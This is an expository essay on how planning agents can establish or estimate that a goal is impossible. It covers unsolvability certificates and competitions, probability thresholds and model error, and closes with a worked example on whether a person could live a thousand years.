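### Merging and shrinking

Merge-and-shrink methods take account of every variable but treat some states as if they were the same. The planner starts with a small map for each variable, showing how it can change. It merges two maps, shrinks the result by fusing states, merges in the next variable's map, and continues until one map covers the whole task. Fusing states never removes a move, so if no route on the final map leads to the goal, the task has no plan.

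Fusing states that differ in a way that matters can hide the fact that no plan exists. If the planner fuses fuel-1 with fuel-0, the last unit of fuel lasts forever in the fused model, and the robot arrives. In *"Distance"? Who Cares?*, Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014) found ways to fuse states without changing whether a plan exists. Suppose the robot also has a lamp that it can switch on or off at any time. The planner can fuse "on" and "off", even if some door opens only when the lamp is on, because the robot can always switch it on. A planner looking for the shortest plan could not do this, because switching the lamp takes an action that the fused model leaves out.

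If the planner fuses states only in such safe ways, the final map has a route to the goal exactly when the task has a plan. That map may still be too large to build. *MS-Unsat and SimulationDominance* (Torralba, Hoffmann and Kissmann, 2016) describes planners that fuse states more freely when it is. These planners can no longer recognise every impossible task from the map, but they can still use it to identify many hopeless states during a search.

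### Dead ends

All these methods work from any state, not only the initial one. If one of them shows that the goal cannot be reached from a state s, then s is a dead end, and a search can skip everything beyond it. An agent acting in the world can use the same test before a step it cannot undo, such as pushing a box against a wall, even when the task as a whole has a plan.

A search that skips dead ends no longer visits every reachable state, so its list of visited states is not a certificate by itself. Eriksson and colleagues complete the list by adding, for each dead end, a set of states with no exit. In one of their Sokoban puzzles, every possible push moves the box into one of two rows that it can never leave, and neither row contains the marked square. The search only has to visit the states the player can reach without pushing the box. Those states and the states with the box in either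 row form the certificate, and the planner never explores how the box could move along the rows.

### The 2016 competition

Planning competitions had long used only solvable tasks, so they did not reward planners for detecting that no plan existed. The first *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, in 2016, awarded points only for correctly identifying unsolvable tasks. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task and had to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown".

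To keep a program from winning by always answering "unsolvable", the organisers mixed in solvable tasks, aimed to make some of them difficult, and avoided obvious differences in how the two kinds looked. A planner that called a solvable task unsolvable was disqualified from that whole domain (a family of related tasks), while one that answered "unknown" only missed the point for that task. The rules penalised a false claim of impossibility far more than a failure to decide, which suits a setting where people will act on the answer.

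The planner Aidos won the competition, and all three versions of it proved more tasks unsolvable than any other entrant, according to the notes released with its code, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in a paper also titled *Fast Downward Aidos*, explain that it runs several methods in turn. The first version spends one second on one method and four on another to catch the easy cases, then divides the remaining time among longer attempts. Aidos relies on three new techniques.

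The first is a pattern database that stores only dead ends. The second, resource detection, looks for a resource the agent can use up but not replenish. For the corridor robot, it would leave fuel out of the model and find the route to room 4 that would use the least fuel. It would then compare that route's four moves with the three units in the tank. It handles only one resource at a time. In tasks with two rovers, it limits the energy of one, so the other can do all the work without its energy use being counted.

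The third technique gives each state a score, called a potential, by adding up weights for the facts that hold in it. If no action ever lowers the score, and the start scores higher than every goal state, then no plan exists. Seipp and colleagues use a pebble puzzle as one of their test domains. Pebbles fill the three squares (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in the corner of a square board. A move removes a pebble from (x, y) and puts new ones on (x+1, y) and (x, y+1), both of which must be empty. The goal is to clear the corner. Weights that prove this impossible are easy to check by hand. Let a pebble on (x, y) have weight

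$$2^{-(x+y)}$$

Each move replaces one pebble with two that each weigh half as much, so the total weight stays at its starting value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The squares of an endless board would weigh 4 in total, so those outside the corner would weigh 2. On a finite board the squares outside the corner weigh less than 2, so even if pebbles filled all of them, they would weigh less than the starting total.

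After the competition, Seipp and colleagues ran Aidos and its parts again on the same tasks and hardware. The three versions of Aidos proved 263, 261 and 251 tasks unsolvable, against 174 for a plain search with the same preparation. Potentials alone proved 234, including all 23 tasks in the competition's pebbling domain, of which the plain search proved six. Resource detection alone proved 34, and they concluded that it gave no advantage. Without the preparation step that uses h² to remove actions that can never apply, the best version would have proved 20 fewer tasks unsolvable.

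### What a checkable proof costs

The competition could catch false claims because the organisers had included tasks with known solutions. A user with a new task doesn't know whether it is solvable, so a certificate is useful for checking the planner's claim. Eriksson and colleagues measured the overhead of certificates on 702 tasks. A planner that used merge-and-shrink proved 223 of them unsolvable within 30 minutes. When it also had to write certificates, it completed 191, and the verifier confirmed 155 of those within four hours each. A method based on delete relaxation proved 212 tasks unsolvable without certificates and 136 with them, of which the verifier confirmed 123. The verifier never found an error, and it failed to confirm certificates only when it ran out of time or memory.

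In *temporal planning*, actions take time and may overlap. In one standard example, an agent mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, with one hand free. If each match burns long enough to mend two fuses, then m matches are too few for f fuses whenever 2m < f. A person can see this by counting, but several planning programs don't derive it and instead search through huge numbers of schedules.

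*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* describes a system that produces checked proofs that temporal planning tasks have no plan. It translates a task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast but unverified program searches the network and writes a certificate, which a verified program checks. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked the proof that any valid plan would appear in the network, so if the network cannot reach its goal, the task has no plan. The AI model Claude wrote over 99 per cent of the part that handles numerical quantities. Users do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because Isabelle checks every step.

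On 397 unsolvable tasks, with half an hour for each, the system certified 75. Among tools without a verified proof, nuXmv proved 146 tasks unsolvable, two versions of TAMER proved 112 and 2, OPTIC proved 106 and UPPAAL proved 66. Checked proofs are therefore practical, but they still cover fewer tasks than the best tools without them. The user also has to trust some unverified parts, including the program that reads the task and the one that expands general actions such as "light a match" into one action per match.

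Better engineering or a different proof format probably cannot make every proof of unsolvability short. Bylander showed that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. If every unsolvable task had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, then NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs, would equal PSPACE, and most researchers believe that the two differ. An agent that finds neither a plan nor a proof should answer "unknown", as the competition allowed.

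### When the model leaves something out

A certificate proves only that no plan exists in the model. The proof still holds for the real world if the model includes an action that the world does not allow, because the agent could not reach the goal even with that extra action. But it may not hold if the model omits something the world does allow. For example, a colleague might be able to carry the robot to room 4, or there might be a fuel can in room 3.

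Leaving a possible action out of the model can have serious consequences in computer security. Bäckström and colleagues mention testers who model an attacker's possible steps and consider a system safe if no plan leads to a break-in. Such a proof covers every combination of the modelled steps, but an attacker might still break in using a step the testers left out.

An agent trying to prove a goal impossible should use a generous model. When it is unsure whether an action is available, it should include the action, and when it is unsure how much fuel a move takes, it should use the lowest plausible figure. If there is still no plan, the agent can be much more confident that the goal is impossible. If there is one, the agent can investigate the doubtful assumptions the plan relies on.

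The agent should also keep the certificate so that it can assess new discoveries quickly. When the agent learns of a new action, it only has to check whether that action leads out of S. Suppose the robot discovers a fuel pump in room 4. It can use the pump only when it is in room 4, and S contains no such state, so the proof still holds. If the robot instead discovers a can with one unit of fuel in room 3, the proof no longer holds. The can takes the robot from (3,0) to (3,1), which is outside S because the sum is 4, and from there the robot can reach its goal.

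A goal can still be impossible after a new action breaks a certificate. Suppose the robot instead finds a charger in room 2 that adds two units but works only on an empty tank. The charger leads from (2,0) to (2,2), which is outside the ten-state set, so that certificate fails. But the robot always enters room 2 with one unit left, so it can never use the charger. The smaller certificate, with only the six reachable states, still holds. When a new action breaks a certificate, the agent should look for either a plan or another proof that none exists.

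## Judging impossibility without a proof

Most goals come without a formal model. Nobody has written down every action open to a library that wants to digitise its archive, so an agent can't prove that no plan exists. It can still estimate the chance of the best plan:

1. List the conditions that any successful plan must meet, and work out the most that the available time, energy, money and access would allow.
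2. Compare what the goal requires with the best result on record.
3. Find out how often similar attempts have succeeded.
4. Add the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.

### Bounding what the goal requires

Suppose a library wants to scan 3 million pages in June. It owns one scanner and has $5,000 to spend, and another scanner costs $4,000. The agent calculates upper limits from figures that favour the goal, as it would with a formal model, so it assumes that the scanners never jam and that nobody pauses to turn a page.

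- **Time:** The scanner handles at most 50 pages a minute. June has 43,200 minutes, so one machine running day and night could scan 2.16 million pages.
- **Money:** The budget covers one more scanner, which raises the limit to 4.32 million.
- **Access:** The building is open for ten hours a day on 22 weekdays. In those hours, two scanners could get through 1.32 million pages.

The goal looks achievable until the agent accounts for the library's opening hours. The calculation also shows the user what to change, since the library may be able to open at night.

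Energy would limit a hoist that runs on a battery, though it doesn't limit the scanners, which run on mains electricity. Lifting 1,000 kg by 100 metres takes at least 981,000 joules, or about 0.27 kilowatt-hours. A battery that holds 0.2 kilowatt-hours can't do it on one charge, however efficient the motor is. Energy limits are especially reliable because conservation of energy applies to every possible hoist, including designs nobody has thought of.

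A limit rules out a goal only if the condition it blocks is necessary for that goal. An agent can easily mistake a feature of familiar plans for a requirement of the goal. The library's pages, for example, don't have to go through its own scanners, because another library may already have scanned copies of the same books. The agent should therefore word the condition as loosely as the goal allows, which here means that images of all the pages must exist by the end of June.

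### Records and base rates

If the library agrees to open day and night, the limits no longer rule the goal out, but each of the two scanners would have to scan 50,000 pages a day. If the best that any similar project has managed is 12,000, the library would need more than four times the record rate.

A record is better evidence of a practical limit the harder people have tried to beat it and the more slowly it is improving. Trained sprinters have spent a century taking about a second off the 100 metres record, so a plan that needs someone to run it in eight seconds is hopeless. Records in a young technology are much weaker evidence. In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

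A base rate is the share of similar attempts that succeeded. Suppose the agent finds 40 projects that set out to beat the scanning record fourfold, and all of them failed. That doesn't make the chance zero. If the true chance were 7 per cent, 40 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.07)^{40} \approx 0.05$$

Counting failures can show that a goal is unlikely to be achieved, but it rarely shows that the chance is negligible. To conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below one in a million, an agent would need about three million failures without a success. It will almost never have that many, so to judge a goal practically impossible, it usually also needs to explain why the attempts fail.

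### An early program that checked its goals

A 1996 program ran several of these checks for a simulated household robot. For each goal, it tried to build a new plan while searching a library of old ones, and it classed the goal as not doable if neither produced a plan. It then tested each plan's hard constraints, which are conditions that the robot needs but can't or won't bring about itself, such as a working charger. At the same time, it compared the plan's costs with its benefits. It dropped any plan that failed either test and chose the remaining plan with the highest net benefit.

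In one sample run, the robot's goal was to recharge its battery. The plan needed 48 of the robot's 50 units of energy and 649 of the 50,400 seconds available. The benefits came to about 210 points and the costs to 76, so the program approved the plan.

Testing the hard constraints first is sensible, because the robot can find out that the charger is broken before it crosses the house. The program also judged whether a goal was doable separately from whether it was worth doing. However, it treated a failure to find a plan as proof that none existed, and it counted the charger as working unless the robot believed it was broken. It also made no allowance for errors in its figures, so the robot would have run out of energy before finishing if the whole plan had taken 5 per cent more than expected.

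### The floor set by model error

When an argument puts the chance of something at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. They were writing about catastrophes, but the same formula applies to goals. Let f be the chance that the argument against the goal is flawed. The agent's chance of success is p_sound if the argument is sound and p_flawed if it isn't, so overall

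$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - f)\,p_{\text{sound}} + f\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

Suppose an argument puts the chance of an event at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the event happens. The total chance of the event is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the argument's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the total would stay above one in a million even if the argument's own estimate fell to one in a trillion.

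For example, the agent in the first section had five guesses at a safe's ten-digit combination. Its chance of opening the safe was one in two billion if every combination was equally likely. But if one safe in a thousand still opens with the factory setting, an agent that uses one guess on that setting has a chance of about one in a thousand, which is two million times higher.

Arguments are flawed often enough to limit how small a probability they can support. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific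 Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure no single human argument is reliable enough to support.

Ord and colleagues look for errors in three places:

- **The calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.
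- **The model:** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **The theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

An agent can check its arithmetic by redoing it and its model by asking what the model leaves out, but it has no similar check for the kind of mistake Kelvin made.

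A second argument that a goal is impossible lowers the minimum chance of error if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. True independence is hard to get, though. The library's limits on time and access both rely on the same count of 3 million pages, so if whoever typed it added a zero, both limits are wrong.

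The floor also depends on what happens if the argument fails. Even if the case against a goal is flawed, somebody still has to find a way to achieve the goal and carry it out. Some tiny probabilities are also reliable despite almost any doubt. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires people to correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. If ten million tickets compete for one prize, their chances can't add up to more than one, so a player with no reason to think their own ticket is special can be confident that its chance is about one in ten million, even without knowing how the draw works. Few goals have this structure, so an agent that arrives at one in a trillion should usually report something like "below one in a million, unless I have misunderstood the situation".

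### How small is small enough

The definition of practical impossibility needs a number ε below which a chance counts as negligible, and mathematicians have argued about that number for three centuries. In a book published in 1713, Jacob Bernoulli called a thing morally certain if its probability fell imperceptibly short of certainty, and morally impossible if its probability was no larger than that shortfall. According to *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), he thought it would be useful for an authority to fix the limits.

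*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces the history of treating very improbable events as practically impossible. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set moral certainty at a probability of 9,999 in 10,000. In 1843 the mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot wrote that a heavy cone balanced on its point is mathematically possible but physically impossible, because its probability is vanishingly small. He also argued that probability theory connects to the real world only by ruling out such events. A theory that gives a coin a one in two chance of heads is compatible with either result of a single toss, but it rules out a thousand heads in a row. Later writers gave the name "Cournot's principle" to the claim that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

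Émile Borel, a French mathematician who defended the principle, proposed several thresholds in 1939. He considered a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. A lower threshold makes sense at a larger scale. One person can ignore a one in a million chance, but if eight billion people each face it, it will happen to about 8,000 of them. Likewise, an agent that rejects a million goals, each with a one in a million chance of success, should expect to be wrong about one.

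*Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) raises two objections. First, any threshold is arbitrary unless ε is somehow a constant of nature. Second, a literal reading rules out everything that happens, because any sufficiently detailed history is very improbable. For example, a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Each order has a probability far below Borel's cosmic threshold, yet every shuffle produces one of them.

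The second objection fails because the outcome must be "singled out in advance". Nobody named that order of the cards before the shuffle, and if someone had, it would almost certainly not have come up. An agent's goal meets this requirement if the agent states it before seeing the result.

The first objection is correct but not serious. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) defines practically certain events as those that happen nearly always in a long series of trials, and accepts that this set is vague. People use vague words such as "tall" without trouble except in borderline cases. An agent can avoid most of the trouble by reporting its probability estimate along with the word "impossible", and by using the estimate itself to decide whether to continue. That decision also depends on how much is at stake (a later section covers tiny chances of enormous payoffs).

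Model error makes the choice between Borel's thresholds mostly irrelevant in practice. For most goals, an agent has no argument reliable enough to establish a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, let alone 10⁻⁵⁰. Even establishing a probability below 10⁻⁶ usually requires two independent arguments, or one argument and good reason to think that the goal would still be out of reach if that argument failed.

### How people and language models judge possibility

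People use more than probability estimates to judge what is possible. The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey found in 2007 that four-year-olds often call an event impossible when it is merely improbable, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Older children and adults do this much less. Shtulman and Carey proposed that young children try to imagine circumstances in which the event could happen and, if they can't, conclude that none exist.

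*Shades of Zero* (2025) reports experiments in which adults could sort events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. But when they rated how likely the events were, they gave the impossible and inconceivable ones essentially the same rating, close to zero. A rating near zero therefore doesn't show which of the two kinds people think an event is. An agent that asks an expert how likely a goal is to be achieved should also ask for the reason, because it should respond differently to a goal that contradicts itself than to one that only requires a tool it lacks.

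In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. They compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "by the brake", which is impossible even though brakes are closely related to cars. In some conditions, every model did worse than chance, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. The models probably gave too much weight to which words tend to occur together.

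These were fairly small models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The test also measured the probability a model assigned to each sentence as text, which may not match its answer to the question "could this happen?" The result is still a good reason not to use a sentence's probability to judge whether a plan could work.

### When nobody can see a way

Adults sometimes judge a hard problem impossible because they can't imagine a solution, much as Shtulman and Carey's four-year-olds said that nobody could find an alligator under the bed. In *On Doing the Impossible* (Read the Sequences), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Looking back on his work on AI, he found that he had only ever used the word in the second sense.

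He argues that someone who doesn't understand a field will see no way to solve many of its problems, including some that are solvable. After a year or two of study, some of these problems look merely difficult. But people who believe a problem is impossible don't study it, so they never find out that they were wrong.

Failing to see a way is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on who was looking. Let m be the chance, before the search, that a workable method exists, and d the chance that the searcher would have found it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a method exists is

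$$\frac{m(1-d)}{1-md}$$

Suppose m, the chance that a method exists, is 50 per cent before anyone searches. If an expert who would find an existing method nine times in ten fails to find one, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If a beginner who would find it one time in ten fails, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. An agent that is new to a field should therefore give little weight to its own failure to think of a plan, and should ask somebody who knows the field.

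This doesn't make every goal worth trying. Yudkowsky himself writes that most people should stick to the possible, and that "learning when to lose hope is an important skill". A method may exist without the agent being able to find it before the deadline, and the search takes years whether or not it succeeds. His examples are also problems that he later came to see as solvable, so they don't show how many seemingly impossible problems stayed impossible after years of work. An agent would need to know that before committing to one.

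In Read the Sequences' *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky adds that anyone who can state exactly why something is impossible is often close to a solution. This is true when people can change the obstacle. For example, once the agent has written "the building is closed at night", the next step is obvious. But knowing that energy is conserved doesn't bring anyone closer to building a perpetual motion machine. Stating the reason is useful in both cases because it shows which kind of obstacle the agent faces.

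### Which grounds have held up

The multiplication method taught at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, and for a very long time people thought no method could be faster. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, aged 23, found one that takes roughly n^1.585 steps. To multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, according to Scientific American, it needs fewer than 57,000 single-digit multiplications instead of a million.

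In 1971 two mathematicians conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough to multiply two n-digit numbers, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that did this. Most experts thought that no faster algorithm existed. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes slightly fewer steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists it together with a similar result for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that most of the other surprising results in the release had been expected to be true, but this one had not.

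People believed in the n log n limit partly because it looked like a natural place to stop. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) call such bounds "pretty" in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* and compare several of them. A 1976 method for planning a round trip guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some researchers tried to prove that no fast method could do better. In 2020 others lowered the figure by 1/10³⁶. A pretty bound can also turn out to be optimal. In October 2026 OpenAI showed how to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and Fortnow and Gasarch called 2.25 a plausible candidate for the true exponent. A month later OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the true exponent. A pretty bound is therefore a reasonable hint about where to look for a proof, but an agent shouldn't rely on it as a reason to give up.

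Expert confidence is little more reliable, and it can be wrong in either direction. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent for matrix multiplication was 2. They thought a faster algorithm existed and only had to be found, but there was none.

*Lower Bounds for Multiplication via Network Coding* (2019) also seemed to prove the n log n limit. It showed that a standard kind of multiplication circuit needs on the order of n log n components if a conjecture from 2004 is true. The conjecture was that, in networks whose links carry messages in both directions, letting the nodes combine messages never allows more traffic than simply passing them on. Researchers had confirmed this for one class of networks after another. In October 2026, *Network Coding Can Beat Routing in Undirected Multiple-Unicast Networks*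 (Zhang, Li and Li, 2026) presented a network for which it is false. The 2019 proof contains no mistake, but it no longer supports the limit because it depends on the conjecture.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is false. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which many on-off switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. Computer scientists had used it for decades to argue that other problems had no fast solution. When an agent reads that a goal is impossible if some hypothesis holds, it should add the chance that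 the hypothesis is false to its estimate of model error.

Complete proofs have held up much better. The Fourier transform now has a limit that doesn't rest on a conjecture. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that if every operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, the smallest possible number of operations for N samples is close to N times the square root of log N. This is lower than the N log N that the standard method takes, and no future discovery will beat it within that model of computation. Methods that use other kinds of operation may still do better. Physical limits such as conservation of energy have held up too. They rest on evidence instead of proof, but the evidence comes from a vast number of tests, and a single limit covers every design.

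The failed verdicts of impossibility are better evidence about mathematics than about goals in general. In mathematics, one clever idea is enough to overturn a limit, and AI systems have recently produced a great many ideas. No such idea will let two scanners process 3 million pages in 220 hours. People also hear much more about verdicts that turned out to be wrong than about the far larger number that nobody had reason to revisit.

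Even the multiplication result changed very little in practice. Outside contributors later checked the algorithm by computer and improved it, and by their figures it saves less than 0.02 per cent on numbers a billion bits long, ignoring any extra overhead. In 2025, an expert could correctly have told a user that no new algorithm would make their multiplications noticeably faster that year. That claim was much easier to support than the claim that no algorithm could ever beat n log n, which was false.

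## A worked example: living for a thousand or a million years

Suppose a healthy 40-year-old asks a planning agent to help them live to 1,000, or to a million. Neither goal contradicts itself or breaks a law of physics, so the agent has to estimate the chances. Any successful plan must get the person through every single year. If q₁ is the chance of dying in the first year, q₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then the chance of surviving n years is

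$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

The answer depends on how large these yearly risks are, and on whether anything will reduce them.

### The record and the base rate

Jeanne Calment of France had the longest verified life, at 122 years and 164 days, according to Saunders (2026), in *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*. She died in 1997, and nobody has beaten her record since. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, is 117. A life of 1,000 years would be about eight times as long as Calment's.

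Zak (2019), in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*, disputes even that record. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, think the evidence against Calment's record is not strong, and their forecasts barely change when they leave her out. The agent doesn't need to settle the question, because the next-oldest person lived to 119, which for practical purposes is just as far from 1,000.

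The base rate is a good guide to the 40-year-old's chances only if ageing remains untreatable. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and died, and there is no credible record of anyone reaching 123. That is over 30,000 times as many failures as the agent needs to put the chance below one in a million, but all of those people lived before anyone could treat ageing.

### How death rates change with age

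In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. They double about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019). If μ₀ is the starting rate and b sets how fast it grows, the rate after x years is

$$\mu(x) = \mu_0 e^{bx}$$

The law works well up to about age 80, but researchers disagree about whether it holds at the oldest ages. In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) studied 3,836 people in Italy who were 105 or older at some point between 2009 and 2015. If death rates had kept rising as they do between 65 and 80, women born in 1904 would have had about a 62 per cent chance of dying within a year at 105, and about 80 per cent at 110. Instead, the death rate was constant after 105, at 0.645 deaths per person per year. A constant rate μ gives a yearly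 chance of death of 1 − e^(−μ), here 47.5 per cent. Demographers call this levelling-off a mortality plateau. One likely reason is that frail people die earlier, leaving an unusually robust group.

Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, replied that mistakes about people's ages could produce the same pattern. Suppose some people recorded as 110 are really 100. They die at the lower rate of 100-year-olds, so they make up a growing share of the survivors and pull the measured death rate down. Official documents don't always prevent such mistakes. Carrie White was counted among the world's oldest people for 24 years before researchers discovered that a clerk's error had changed her age from 102 to 116. Newman adds that 8 per cent of the cases in a similar collection were errors.

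Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, defended the Italian study, which he co-wrote. He argued that Newman's explanation needs implausibly many errors at the highest ages, and that the way Italy registered births rules out such clerical mistakes for people over 110. Later work has mostly supported the plateau. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, analysed Italian, French and international records and found a constant 49 per cent chance of surviving each year after 108. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid rise in death rates after that age in any population it examined. The question is still open, though, as *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* (2024) notes, and very few people live long enough to provide data beyond 114.

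The calculation below assumes that the plateau is real. If the critics are right and death rates keep rising, the chances of a very long life are even lower than the calculation gives.

### The chance if people keep ageing

Assume that the person has already reached 110 and has an even chance of surviving each year after that. Reaching 1,000 takes another 890 years, so the chance is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{890} \approx 10^{-268}$$

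The exact survival rate hardly matters. The chance of living for a thousand years is about 10⁻²⁴⁹ with Barbi and colleagues' figure and about 10⁻²⁷⁶ with Belzile and colleagues'. With an even chance of surviving each year, the chance of living for a million years is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰.

The same model explains how somebody could live to 122, as Calment did. A person who has reached 110 has about a one in 5,600 chance of reaching her age. Pearce and Raftery used a database of 1,119 people from 13 countries who had died at 110 or older. The chance that at least one person in a group that size would match her age is about 18 per cent, which is unlikely but believable.

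Pearce and Raftery combined a model of this kind with projections of how many people in those countries will reach 110. They estimated the chance that at least one person reaches each of these ages between 2020 and 2100:

| Age | Chance that someone reaches it |
|---|---|
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 136 | 0.2% |
| 142 | 0.003% |

Some researchers expect someone to break Calment's record this century because many more people will reach 110. But when half of that group dies each year, doubling its size adds only about one year to the likely record. At that death rate, the world would need about 10²⁶⁸ people aged 110 for one of them to be likely to reach 1,000. Human lives could therefore stay short even if they have no fixed limit.

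### Feller's thousand-year-old man

Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, gave a similar calculation based on the formulas behind the mortality tables of the time. The proportion of men who survive 1,000 years came out at about

$$\frac{1}{10^{10^{36}}}$$

Feller's denominator has 10³⁶ zeros, while the one from the plateau calculation has only 268. The gap is this large because the formulas Feller used have no plateau. If the death rate kept doubling every eight years, it would double 111 times between the ages of 110 and 1,000.

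Feller was explaining how to choose the possible outcomes in a model of human lifespan. A model could include a maximum age, but that would imply that a person can live for x years but not for x years and two seconds. Feller found that as unappealing as unlimited life. He preferred to allow every age and give the extreme ones tiny probabilities, which he called "compatible with our notion of impossibility". This also simplifies the formulas, and it contradicts no experience, because far too few people are born to test such a small proportion.

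The agent can likewise call a 1,000-year life practically impossible for people who age, without naming an age that nobody can pass. It should not take the size of the exponent seriously, because changing the model changed the exponent from 268 to 10³⁶ but left the conclusion the same.

### Allowing for a treatment

All these calculations assume that people keep ageing, so the agent still has to add the chance that this assumption is wrong. Most obviously, it would be wrong if someone found a treatment for ageing.

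Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that medicine stops ageing in time for the 40-year-old. Suppose too that the person then has a one in 2,000 chance of dying each year from accidents, violence and the remaining diseases. That is roughly the risk for a young adult in a rich country today. To keep the sum simple, apply that risk to all 1,000 years:

$$0.99 \times 10^{-268} + 0.01 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.006$$

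The person has about a 0.6 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. Almost all of that chance comes from the second term, so a more precise estimate of death rates at 110 would barely change the answer. The agent should spend its time improving the 1 per cent estimate instead.

### How likely is a treatment?

In 2024 the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of the eight countries where people live longest, plus the United States and Hong Kong. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019 in almost all of them. Even in Hong Kong, the longest-lived of these populations, the researchers expect only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to Whac-a-Mole, because the longer people live,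 the faster new diseases appear.

The study uses "radical life extension" to mean a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, as happened for most of the twentieth century. The 40-year-old's goal would require a much faster rise, because at that pace life expectancy would take about 3,000 years to go from 80 to 1,000.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) forecasts how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the countries with the highest life expectancy, each birth year from 1900 to 1938 had gained about 0.46 years on the one before. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Under all six forecasting methods, the gains were instead 37 to 52 per cent smaller, and no group born by 2000 is forecast to live to 100 on average.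 Even if death rates fell twice as fast as the main forecast assumed, the gains would still be smaller than before. *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* (Zheng, van Raalte and Sasson, 2026) also notes that death rates in several rich countries have been falling more slowly recently.

Advocates of life extension reply that past trends are a poor guide, because medicine has treated the diseases of old age and not ageing itself. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that an industry working on the causes of ageing should achieve much more over several decades than one that treats its symptoms. Aubrey de Grey, the best-known advocate, goes further in *Escape Velocity* (2004), arguing that a modest success in extending life could lead to advances far beyond what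 most experts expect. The title refers to the idea that the first treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive, as long as better ones keep arriving fast enough.

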